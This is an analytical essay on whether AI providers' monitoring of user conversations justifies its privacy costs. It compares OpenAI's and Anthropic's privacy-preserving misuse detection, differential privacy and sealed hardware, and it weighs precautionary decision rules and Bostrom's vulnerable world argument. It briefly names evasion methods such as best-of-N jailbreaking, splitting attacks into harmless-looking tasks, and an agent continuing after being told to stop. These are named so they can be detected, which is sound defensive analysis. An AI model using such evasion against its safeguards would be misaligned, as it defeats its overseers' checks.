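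Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has argued for years that a system built to let someone look for criminals exposes everyone else. In 2023 she said that Signal would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) introduces an interview with her about the case by noting that illegal activity almost certainly takes place on Signal without her knowledge. Signal never has to decide whether to report a message, because it can't read any. This means some threats will go unseen, and anyone who takes this position has to accept that openly.

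Geist's proposal seems the best place to start, but Eby and Giansante are right that transparency alone would leave the decision with the company. A law could set a common threshold for reporting and protect companies that reasonably decide not to report. Without that protection, the law would give companies another reason to refer anyone who might conceivably embarrass them later.

### Doubt about people and doubt about models

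The companies justify monitoring partly by saying that nobody yet knows what their strongest models can do. That uncertainty played no part in the decision OpenAI faced in June 2025. The danger in Tumbler Ridge was a person with access to guns, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether she meant what she wrote, which would have been just as hard to judge from a diary.

Not knowing what a model can do doesn't help a company judge whether a user is dangerous, because that uncertainty applies equally to everyone who uses the model. A pharmacist who asks about poisonings and a man planning to poison his wife have access to the same unexplored abilities. A reviewer can tell them apart only by their words and actions, even after learning that the model might be more dangerous than expected.

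A defender of referrals could reply that a more capable model raises the stakes. Suppose that a referral does harm *C* to an innocent user and prevents harm *B* if the user is dangerous. On average it does more good than harm when the probability that the user is dangerous exceeds

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

The threshold is 10% if *B* is 9 times *C*, and 1% if *B* is 99 times *C*. Someone who might be able to build a biological weapon with a new model could therefore merit a referral on weaker evidence than someone threatening a fistfight.

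This reply is sound but incomplete. Ignorance about the model affects only *B*, and the company can usually reduce that part of the danger itself by blocking the request or closing the account. A referral adds protection against what the user might do without the model, or with another one. That danger depends on the user's intentions and means, so a company still needs evidence about the user before it calls the police.

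Studying a model's risks and reporting a user to the police require different records. Researchers studying what a model can do need its answers and the prompts that produced them, but rarely the user's name. A company making a police referral needs the name above all. If it searches its research records for violent people, it is using them for a purpose other than the one they were collected for, which is known as function creep.

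## Can misuse be detected with less intrusion?

Courts, thieves and prying staff endanger users mainly when a company stores their conversations in readable form. Since August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have claimed that they can find misuse across many requests without storing conversations this way. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises business customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)" along with state-of-the-art protection against attackers. If that is right, businesses no longer have to give up privacy for safety.

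### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) adds a step to zero data retention (ZDR). When a bank sends a request through the API, for example, the model answers and classifiers check that exchange on its own, as they already did under ZDR. The text stays in storage that the bank controls and has to set up. OpenAI's software then checks related exchanges together for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that continues after someone has told it to stop.

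When the software finds such a pattern, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the activity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The bank receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff can't open the text even then, but they can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate using its own records and may show OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal.

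In another version, OpenAI stores the text itself in encrypted form. The company said in August that the customer would control the keys and that its own staff would have no copy. But under OpenAI's developer documentation, people may review these logs if the law requires it, which would require someone to decrypt the text. A customer considering this version should therefore ask whether OpenAI could comply with a court order alone or would need the customer's key. In either version, staff still review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material.

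OpenAI began rolling PSP out in September, according to iXBT.com's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). A month earlier, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* had pointed out that outsiders could not check the central claim until OpenAI published a technical white paper. The documentation now refers readers to that paper, which outsiders can use to look for flaws in the design but not to confirm that OpenAI's servers run the software it describes.

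### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic has released Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), but only as a public beta. A bank that wants to use Fable 5.1 under EFS supplies a storage account with Amazon or Google. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* reports that the bank's prompts and the model's answers move into that account, and that Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. The bank holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and must keep the text for 30 days.

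Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service would use Anthropic's software to run occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and keeps the text within its own environment.

If a scan finds something suspicious, the software creates a Safety Case, which lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The bank's security team looks up the transcripts, decides whether the misuse is real and reports back to Anthropic. According to Exame, the customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly, so the team presumably needs its own copy or a tool to open them.

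Anthropic's September announcement said the flags would go directly to customers. By November, Turow was saying that Anthropic would get an alert too, though not the related text. The protections are also optional. Anthropic lists customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate settings, and a bank that wants all of the promised privacy must turn on all three.

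The table compares both systems with the arrangement that customers disliked, in which Anthropic or its cloud partner stores the text.

| | 30-day storage by the provider | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Servers of Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer's storage, or encrypted on OpenAI's | The customer's cloud account |
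| Who can decrypt it | The provider | The customer, according to OpenAI in August | The customer; the provider's software during scans |
| What software scans | Single exchanges and patterns across them | The same | The same |
| What the provider's staff receive | Flagged text, through controlled access | Category and severity | An alert and metadata |
| Who investigates a flag | The provider | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer, which reports back |
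| Main exceptions | Longer storage of flagged text | Possible child abuse images; OpenAI can impose human review on specific customers after notice | Eligible organisations only; each protection is opt-in |

Software scans the bank's text in all three arrangements, so "complete privacy" is an exaggeration. The label that reaches the provider is also new information about the bank and its staff. Still, Anthropic holds none of the stored text, so a thief who broke into its systems wouldn't find it and a court couldn't order the company to hand it over.

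Some of that danger moves to the bank. The older form of ZDR didn't require anybody to keep a complete record of what employees asked Claude, but EFS requires the bank to keep one for 30 days, and the bank's opponents in a lawsuit could ask for it. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia made a similar point about OpenAI's design in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He argued that zero retention shifts the burden of investigation rather than removing it, and that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it stores some information.

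### When the customer investigates itself

Customers have information that the provider's reviewers lack. If a hospital pharmacist's question about poisonings triggers an alert, the hospital can quickly confirm that she is a pharmacist. A bank can ask an employee whether he sent 400 requests at three in the morning or whether someone has stolen his credentials. In these cases the customer is likely to be the victim of any misuse, so it has a strong reason to investigate properly.

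A customer has less reason to report misuse when its own managers are responsible, or when the whole company is a front. The consultant who built Mali's telephone surveillance system with Claude almost certainly wouldn't have reported himself. A bank might also prefer to dismiss an alert about a star trader. Anthropic receives an alert in these cases, but if the customer says it was a false alarm, Anthropic can't read the transcript to check. It can refuse to serve customers that dismiss too many alerts, though this would also punish customers whose work is unusual but lawful.

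OpenAI's arrangement has the opposite weakness, because the company can act against an account without reading anything. In the earlier worked example, fewer than 1% of flags were correct before human review and about 13% afterwards. The share of correct flags should be higher for alerts based on many requests, but nobody has published that figure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives. A bank can appeal by disclosing the text, but then loses the confidentiality it signed up for.

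For the most serious categories of alert, the customer and the provider could agree in advance on an independent reviewer with the necessary clearances, who would read the flagged transcripts and tell the provider only whether the alert was justified. Companies already let outside auditors see their confidential books because auditors owe duties to people other than the company's managers. An independent reviewer would also help small firms. As Help Net Security observes, customers must now staff the alert queue themselves, and many small firms have no security team.

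### Storing less than the full text

A provider can keep some information about a conversation without keeping its full text. The times and classifier scores of each account's requests might be enough to reveal the repeated prompts of best-of-N jailbreaking, because 300 requests in an hour that all narrowly pass the same filter are suspicious whatever they say. Anthropic has not published a comparison of how many attacks it could detect from the classifier results it already keeps under ZDR and how many it could detect only with the text.

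Scores would be less useful against an attack divided into innocent-looking tasks, because each task might score close to zero. To connect the tasks, software needs some record of what they were about. It could store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. But in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of passages about 25 words long from their embeddings alone. A company that discards a conversation but keeps its embedding may therefore still hold much of the text.

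### Learning from use without reading chats

Companies monitor partly to find out how people use a new model. For this they need totals and patterns, and seldom who wrote what. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool for this purpose. Clio has a language model write a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. Other software groups similar summaries, drops groups that come from too few accounts, and has the model name and describe the rest. Finally, the model removes descriptions that might identify someone. An analyst sees a heading such as "help with tax forms" and how common that use is, but not the conversations.

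Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics it already knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In privacy tests graded by a Claude model, little private information survived to the last stage. Clio also revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic closed the accounts. Clio also found mistakes by the safety classifiers, which had flagged people discussing fights in Dungeons & Dragons.

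Later research found that these protections can fail against a deliberate attack. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz wrote chats designed to be grouped with a target's chat and planted them in a copy of Clio. Knowing only the target's basic demographics and one symptom, they could extract the person's medical history from the published descriptions in 39% of cases. The chats were artificial, and an attacker would need to see Clio's output, which is usually internal. But the model meant to catch private details missed serious leaks.

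Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead of relying on a model's judgement. The analyst adds random noise, so that the report would come out nearly the same whether or not any one person's data were included. For a report *R*, any set of possible results *S*, and two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in that person's data, the method must satisfy

P(*R*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*R*(*D′*) in *S*) + δ

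A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. When ε is 1, including someone's chats can raise the chance of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from δ. In *Urania* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Google built a version of Clio with this guarantee. They also tried to work out whether a given chat was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is certainty, they scored 0.53, compared with 0.58 for a version without the guarantee. But stronger privacy leaves fewer and vaguer topics.

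Differential privacy also limits what a company can learn about danger. It hides the contribution of any one person, so it would hide a lone user planning an epidemic. Clio's minimum group size has a similar effect. A company could use these methods to measure how many people ask about security flaws or how a new model changes people's work, but to find the rare, catastrophic misuse that best justifies monitoring, it would have to lower the protections for that search.

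### Structured transparency

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues argued in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) that many conflicts between privacy and other goals come from crude ways of sharing information. A doorman who needs to know only that a customer is over 18 also learns her name and address, because they're on the same card. Once someone has a copy, it's also hard to stop them from using it for something else. Structured transparency means letting people learn only what they need for an agreed purpose. A sniffer dog at an airport comes close, since it can find explosives in a suitcase without showing anyone the clothes.

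Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which can be applied to a bank that uses EFS or PSP:

- Input privacy means that software can process the bank's text without anyone reading it.
- Output privacy means that the result reveals no more than intended. A label such as "possible cyberattack" reveals little, whereas a summary of the conversation could reveal nearly everything.
- Input verification means that the records are genuine and complete. An employee who could delete entries from the bank's store could hide an attack.
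- Output verification means that the agreed software really produced the result.
- Flow governance means that the parties have settled who can change the rules, so that one of them can't quietly do so alone.

The two systems do best on output privacy, because the provider's staff receive so little. They are weaker on governance. The bank controls the store, but the provider decides what counts as misuse and writes the software that scans for it. Anthropic says the scans look for serious misuse "including" cyber and biological weapons and stolen credentials, which leaves room for other categories. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in finding customers who copy its models. Customers would be better protected if the software could not search their stored text for a new category of misuse without their approval.

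### Sealed hardware

In both systems, the provider's computers still have to decrypt the bank's text to answer a request or scan a conversation. Confidential computing aims to keep the provider's administrators from reading the text during that time. The processor isolates part of the machine and keeps the data there encrypted in memory. It then computes a fingerprint of the software running inside and signs it with a key built into the chip, a procedure called remote attestation. The bank's computer compares the fingerprint with the expected one and sends the text only if they match.

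OpenAI is testing this approach under the name Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman announced a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. Prompts and answers would stay encrypted while the model works on them. In principle, safety classifiers could run inside the same sealed environment and send out only a label. This would provide much of the output verification that a white paper can't.

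A matching fingerprint shows that the software hasn't changed since someone inspected it, so the method depends on that inspection. Apple uses a similar method for requests that its devices send to the cloud, and it publishes its server software for researchers to examine. AI companies may not want to publish their classifiers, because attackers would study them too. The companies could show the classifiers to a few trusted inspectors instead, but classifiers change as attackers adapt, and every update needs another inspection. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

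The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which most criminals lack but the company running the data centre has. That company is the one customers are trying to avoid having to trust.

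Outsiders may soon be able to check some of OpenAI's claims from inside the company. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. For customers, the most useful test would be for such assessors to try to get readable text out of PSP with an OpenAI employee's access.

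### Measures that could replace some monitoring

A provider that knows who its users are may need to read less of what they write. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some API customers for government identification before letting them use certain models. A provider could likewise answer a licensed laboratory's questions about toxins while refusing the same questions from unverified users. Such checks can reduce false flags for virologists and security consultants and make it harder for banned users to return.

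Identity checks collect sensitive data too. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that attackers had obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor that handled appeals about users' ages. A verified name also makes stored conversations more dangerous, because it ties them to a confirmed identity. Providers could avoid much of this risk with digital credentials that prove only one fact. For example, a licensing body could confirm that someone is a registered pharmacist without giving the provider her name. These credentials would still exclude capable people without formal posts, and a thief could use a stolen one.

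When a company restricts a model to a small group, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, it has no public use of that model to monitor. The approved partners give up more information about themselves, but they know why and can negotiate the terms.

Companies can also limit what a model knows. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the material in up to 10,000 steps of further training, and performed about as well on unrelated tasks. Filtering the training data does not reduce users' privacy. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and the filter may remove knowledge that honest biologists need. In cybersecurity, it would be harder to separate an attacker's skills from a defender's.

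Checks outside the assistant can also be less intrusive than monitoring conversations. Many companies that make DNA to order compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks reveal what a laboratory is working on, which can be commercially sensitive, but they cover far fewer people than monitoring an assistant's users would. They also work when someone has planned the project with an unmonitored open-weight model. They don't protect against cyberattacks, which don't require buying DNA.

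Delaying a model's release gives a company time to run more tests before there are any customers to monitor. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused some training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Delay doesn't reduce future users' privacy, though they have to wait for the model's benefits. It may reduce employees' privacy, since OpenAI also says it monitors every internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. The company still monitors most external use, so it is using delay in addition to monitoring, not as a substitute.

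### Consumers are still left out

The pharmacist gains nothing from PSP or EFS when she uses her own account at home. PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* limits access to organisations that Anthropic approves. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reports that the June storage rule still applies to other users of the strongest models.

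In *teen safety freedom and privacy*, OpenAI says it is developing features to keep users' data private even from its own employees. Software would still look for serious misuse, and staff might review the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life.

Such protection is harder to build for consumers, who mostly have no cloud storage account and no security team. The bigger obstacle is that a bank can investigate an employee, but a consumer under suspicion is both the customer and the suspect, so someone else has to read the flagged text. A company could encrypt consumers' chats with a key that it shares with an outside body, so that a reviewer could open an exchange only if it had been flagged and both organisations agreed. Staff could then no longer browse unflagged chats, and a court would have to persuade two organisations instead of one.

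Sealed hardware is already available to consumers on a small scale. Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike has launched Confer, an assistant that runs open-weight models inside such hardware so that the operator can't read the chats. But Confer doesn't have to find rare attackers among hundreds of millions of users of a frontier model, and no large provider appears to have shown that it can find them while offering consumers the same protection.

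## How can safety and privacy be weighed when the probabilities are unknown?

The simplest way to judge monitoring is to compare the harm it can be expected to prevent with the privacy it costs. On this test, monitoring is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *N* × *c*

Here *p* is the chance that someone will use the model to cause a disaster in the coming year, *H* is the harm it would do, and *e* is the share of that harm that monitoring would prevent on average. *N* is the number of users, and *c* is the average cost of monitoring per user, in money.

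The figures in this example are invented, because companies know how many users they have but can only guess at the other quantities. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant and monitoring costs each of them $5 a year in lost privacy, or $500 million in total. Suppose also that a disaster would do $100 billion of harm and that monitoring would avert 10% of it, or $10 billion. Monitoring then breaks even when *p*, the yearly probability of a disaster, is 5%, because 5% of $10 billion is $500 million.

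### What each step adds

A company can also do only some of the monitoring. Suppose that automated review alone, in which a classifier scores each conversation and then discards it, gives four fifths of the benefit for a fifth of the cost. It would avert $8 billion of harm for $100 million, so it breaks even when *p* is 1.25%. Storing conversations and having people read them would avert the other $2 billion for the remaining $400 million. That extra intrusion is worthwhile only if *p* is above 20%.

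| Chance of a disaster | Net benefit of automated review alone | Net benefit of full monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$20 million | −$400 million |
| 3% | $140 million | −$200 million |
| 10% | $700 million | $500 million |
| 25% | $1.9 billion | $2 billion |

At 10%, a company could truthfully say that full monitoring does more good than harm, even though automated review alone would do better. Each added step therefore has to be justified by what it adds. Any estimate of the benefit of Anthropic's storage rule, for example, should exclude the attacks that its real-time classifiers already stop.

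The result also depends heavily on the size of the disaster. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If *H* were that large, full monitoring would break even at a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,200. If attackers could easily switch to an unmonitored model, *e* might be 1% instead of 10%, which would raise the break-even chance to 50% with the original *H*. People who agree on how likely an attack is may therefore still disagree about monitoring because they differ on whether it would stop the attack.

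A break-even figure is useful even when *p* is unknown, because it shows what a supporter of the measure has to believe. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied this method to American homeland security in 2011. They concluded that the increase in spending since 2001 would pay for itself only if it prevented more than 1,600 attacks a year on the scale of the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. People could doubt that the number of attacks was that high without knowing what it was.

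The method often gives a less clear answer for a new AI model. A yearly chance of 1 in 3,200 is neither obviously too high nor obviously too low for an engineered epidemic.

### Precautionary rules

In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This is a weak form of the precautionary principle because it only removes an excuse for doing nothing. Stronger forms treat the uncertainty itself as a reason to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that philosophers also discuss such principles as rules of rational choice under uncertainty or ignorance, where ordinary decision theory lacks the probabilities it needs.

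One such rule is maximin. The decision-maker compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who always followed it would hardly leave the house, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), reserves it for decisions that meet certain conditions. He takes three of them from John Rawls and adds the last:

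- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are all realistic.

An engineered epidemic meets the condition that the probability is unknown, because there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to estimate it. It would be unacceptable, and there is enough evidence that models can help with biology to call it realistic. Ordinary fraud does not qualify, because companies see enough of it to estimate how common it is, and society can survive it.

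The condition about gains is harder to meet, and whether it is met depends on which cautious option the company is considering. Withholding a model would mean giving up medical research and other work that people care about a great deal. Releasing it with monitoring means users give up some privacy, which is a small loss for most of them but may be a larger one for someone like the pharmacist.

Using maximin to defend any monitoring is also problematic, because monitoring might not prevent an epidemic. The table shows the possible outcomes.

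| | No attack | An attack that monitoring would stop | An attack that monitoring would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Privacy lost | Privacy lost | Epidemic, and privacy lost |
| No monitoring | Nothing lost | Epidemic | Epidemic |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Strictly applied, it leads to not monitoring, because an epidemic is possible either way, and an epidemic plus a loss of privacy is slightly worse than an epidemic alone. The rule would lead to monitoring only if monitoring made an epidemic impossible, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims.

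Another rule for choosing without probabilities, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, leads to the opposite answer. The decision-maker works out each option's "regret" in each possible situation, meaning how much worse it turns out than the best available option, and picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. A company that didn't monitor might fail to stop an epidemic, which would be a greater regret than the privacy lost by monitoring needlessly, so this rule favours monitoring.

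But the rule leads to far too much monitoring. It recommends monitoring whenever the loss of privacy is less than half the harm of the disaster, however unlikely the attack is. In the invented example, a company could impose a cost of almost $500 on each user, almost a hundred times the $5 assumed there.

Since the two rules disagree so completely, a company has to ask how likely an attack is and how often monitoring would stop it. Even without a precise probability, it may have good reason to think the chance is well below 10%. That rough judgement is worth using, particularly when the rules that ignore it give such strange results.

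Gardiner's last condition also requires a rough judgement, because calling an outcome realistic implies that its probability is above some minimum. Yet the rule is meant for cases where nobody can state the probability. A company that decides alone which dangers are realistic therefore settles much of the argument before it applies the rule.

*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, rejects the idea that any single decision rule captures what people mean by precaution. It suggests that several precautionary practices from navigation do better. For instance, a captain in fog slows down and posts a lookout without needing to work out the worst thing that could happen. The equivalent for an AI company might be to release a model more slowly and pay closer attention to the first users.

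It is also unclear whether ignorance is the right basis for precaution. In a 1961 thought experiment, Daniel Ellsberg offered a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on, a preference called ambiguity aversion. Risk avoidance, by contrast, means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better foundation for a precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion.

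If that is right, the companies' emphasis on what they don't know is partly misplaced. The main reason for caution about biological weapons is how many people could die, and that reason would remain even if we knew that the yearly chance of an attack was exactly 1 in 1,000. Likewise, a company that knows little about what a model can do has no special reason to monitor its users if the worst realistic outcome is mild.

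### The worst case of surveillance

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. A government that bans a pesticide as a precaution may expose people to malaria. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people focus on some dangers and overlook others. A danger that is easy to picture gets more attention than it deserves, especially just after a disaster.

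Surveillance also has a worst case, lasting repression. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on threats to human survival, told UnHerd that existential risks could include a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia" that nobody could overthrow. Someone who supports monitoring because an epidemic is possible must therefore explain why the possibility of repression doesn't count equally against it.

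It would not be technically difficult for a company to retrain an assistant's safety system to find users who ask about organising a strike instead of users who ask about pathogens. The obstacles are mainly legal and political. A government would have to compel the company or win its cooperation, and the country's courts and voters would have to allow it. That seems unlikely in any given year in a stable democracy, but nobody can reliably estimate its probability, or that of an engineered epidemic.

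The dangers of an epidemic and of lasting repression don't simply cancel out. A few people could start an epidemic within months, while lasting repression needs many people to cooperate for years, which gives others time to resist. But a company has more control over how much it adds to the danger of repression, because this depends on how it builds the monitoring system. A store of readable conversations under people's real names would be far more useful to a future dictator than a classifier that discards each conversation after checking it. Anyone who takes both worst cases seriously therefore has a reason to prefer systems that look for attacks without building such a store.

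Sunstein still accepts a narrower principle of caution against catastrophe, under which decision-makers also consider what precautions cost and what dangers they create. According to Sagar's *Who Holds the Balance*, Sunstein proposes two remedies for excessive fear. The first is systematic cost-benefit analysis. The second is a set of rules under which courts would require the legislature to approve measures that restrict liberty and would be sceptical of restrictions on particular groups.

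The scepticism about burdens on particular groups also applies to AI monitoring. Voters or customers can judge whether a burden is worth bearing when everyone shares it, but if it falls mainly on virologists or on speakers of one language, most people can enjoy the protection while others bear the burden. The companies introduced their monitoring rules without legislative approval.

### Waiting and learning

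In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A government that preserves the land can still build later, but it can't restore the wilderness after building. If the government expects to get useful information later, it has an extra reason to choose the option it can reverse.

Defenders of monitoring can argue that a company can stop it later, whereas deaths in an epidemic are irreversible. It therefore seems sensible to monitor first, find out how dangerous the model is, and stop if the danger turns out to be small. This is probably the best argument for monitoring a new model during its first months.

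Monitoring and its effects can be hard to reverse. A company can delete its own logs and restore wrongly closed accounts, but it can't delete copies that a thief or a court has already obtained, or undo an arrest that followed from its referral to the police. Police may also come to depend on such referrals and oppose ending them.

Waiting can also mean studying a danger before deciding whether to intrude further. In the invented example, storing and reading conversations was worthwhile only above a 20% chance of disaster. Suppose the company thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The average is 16%, so it should not store conversations. But suppose a study could show which figure is right before the year begins. If it is 30%, storing conversations would avert an expected $600 million of harm for $400 million, a gain of $200 million. If it is 2%, the company carries on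 without storing them. Since each result is equally likely, the study is worth up to $100 million.

No real study would give such a clear answer, and a disaster could happen while the company waited for the results. But the biology trial with 2025 models cost $1.9 million, which is little if the stakes are anywhere near as high as companies suggest. In that case, a company that stores millions of people's conversations but doesn't fund such trials has its priorities wrong.

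### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument for building surveillance before anyone has seen the danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

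Bostrom illustrates this with "easy nukes". Real nuclear bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through metal placed between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and many cities would have been destroyed.

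The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, no institution can reliably solve global cooperation problems, and people have very varied motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

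Of the kinds of vulnerability Bostrom distinguishes, surveillance matters most for the one in which destruction becomes easy for individuals. He considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy and that no punishment would deter them. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Persuasion would not help much, because one remaining attacker might be enough. He suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. He argues that states could stabilise this kind of world only by watching their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack.

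Bostrom's picture of such a system is deliberately disturbing. In the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings in real time and sends suspicious ones to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and machines check the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global output.

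AI companies already monitor conversations in the same sequence, with software scanning every conversation and people examining what it flags. The differences are still large, because an assistant receives only what its users choose to type, and they can end the conversation.

Bostrom also explains why waiting for clear evidence might fail. A surveillance system of this kind would take years to build, but a blogger could need only an afternoon to discover a destructive use for a newly published biology paper. One answer is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone could later use the system to impose totalitarian rule. He suggests reducing that risk by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate.

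An AI company could similarly leave conversation storage off, ready to switch on if evidence of a grave danger appeared. It would then have no earlier conversations to search if the attacker had been planning for months, but before storage began, it would hold no innocent people's conversations that it could lose or misuse.

Bostrom gives no verdict on whether surveillance would be desirable overall, despite his reputation as an advocate of it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says little about the drawbacks of surveillance because he considers them well known, but he acknowledges that it could protect despots and make people more guarded and conventional. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, so it does not support monitoring for spam or for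 competitors who copy a model.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't clearly support what AI companies do now. The panopticon stabilises a vulnerable world only if it catches almost every attacker, and a company that monitors its own users can't catch attackers who use unmonitored models. Anyone who followed the argument consistently would soon want to monitor every computer powerful enough to run one.

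The article's more modest recommendation, which fits the companies better, is to target measures where black balls seem most likely. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order so that people don't need their own machines. A company that keeps a powerful model on its own servers and checks for attempts to build weapons is in a similar position. This is an ordinary argument for supervising a dangerous service carefully, and it holds whether or not black balls exist.

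### Replies to Bostrom

Some critics doubt that the world is as vulnerable as Bostrom fears. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is reassuring if an attack needs many participants, but much less so if one person could do it, since even one in a billion people is about eight worldwide.

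The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. His *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such easy means of destruction are extremely unlikely to be found. He notes that neither view can be tested in the usual way, because both concern technologies that nobody has invented. People's opinions depend a good deal on their training, since a physicist has seen simple rules produce enormous explosions and an economist may have no such examples in mind. This is a reason to distrust anyone's confident figure for *p*.

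Nielsen is reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy and suspects that there are others. He asks whether it is possible to design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic dangers while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. He finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems have operated with little outside oversight or competition, because this means obvious improvements remain untried. He doesn't offer a design, so for now the idea is a goal for researchers and can't justify any existing system.

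Surveillance might increase the danger it is meant to reduce. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that living under totalitarian rule turns some people against humanity. If surveillance made a society more totalitarian, it could create more potential attackers, whom the state would then want to watch more closely. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and a safety classifier seems unlikely to have this effect. Still, the break-even formula leaves out the possibility that monitoring could change *p* as well as *e*.

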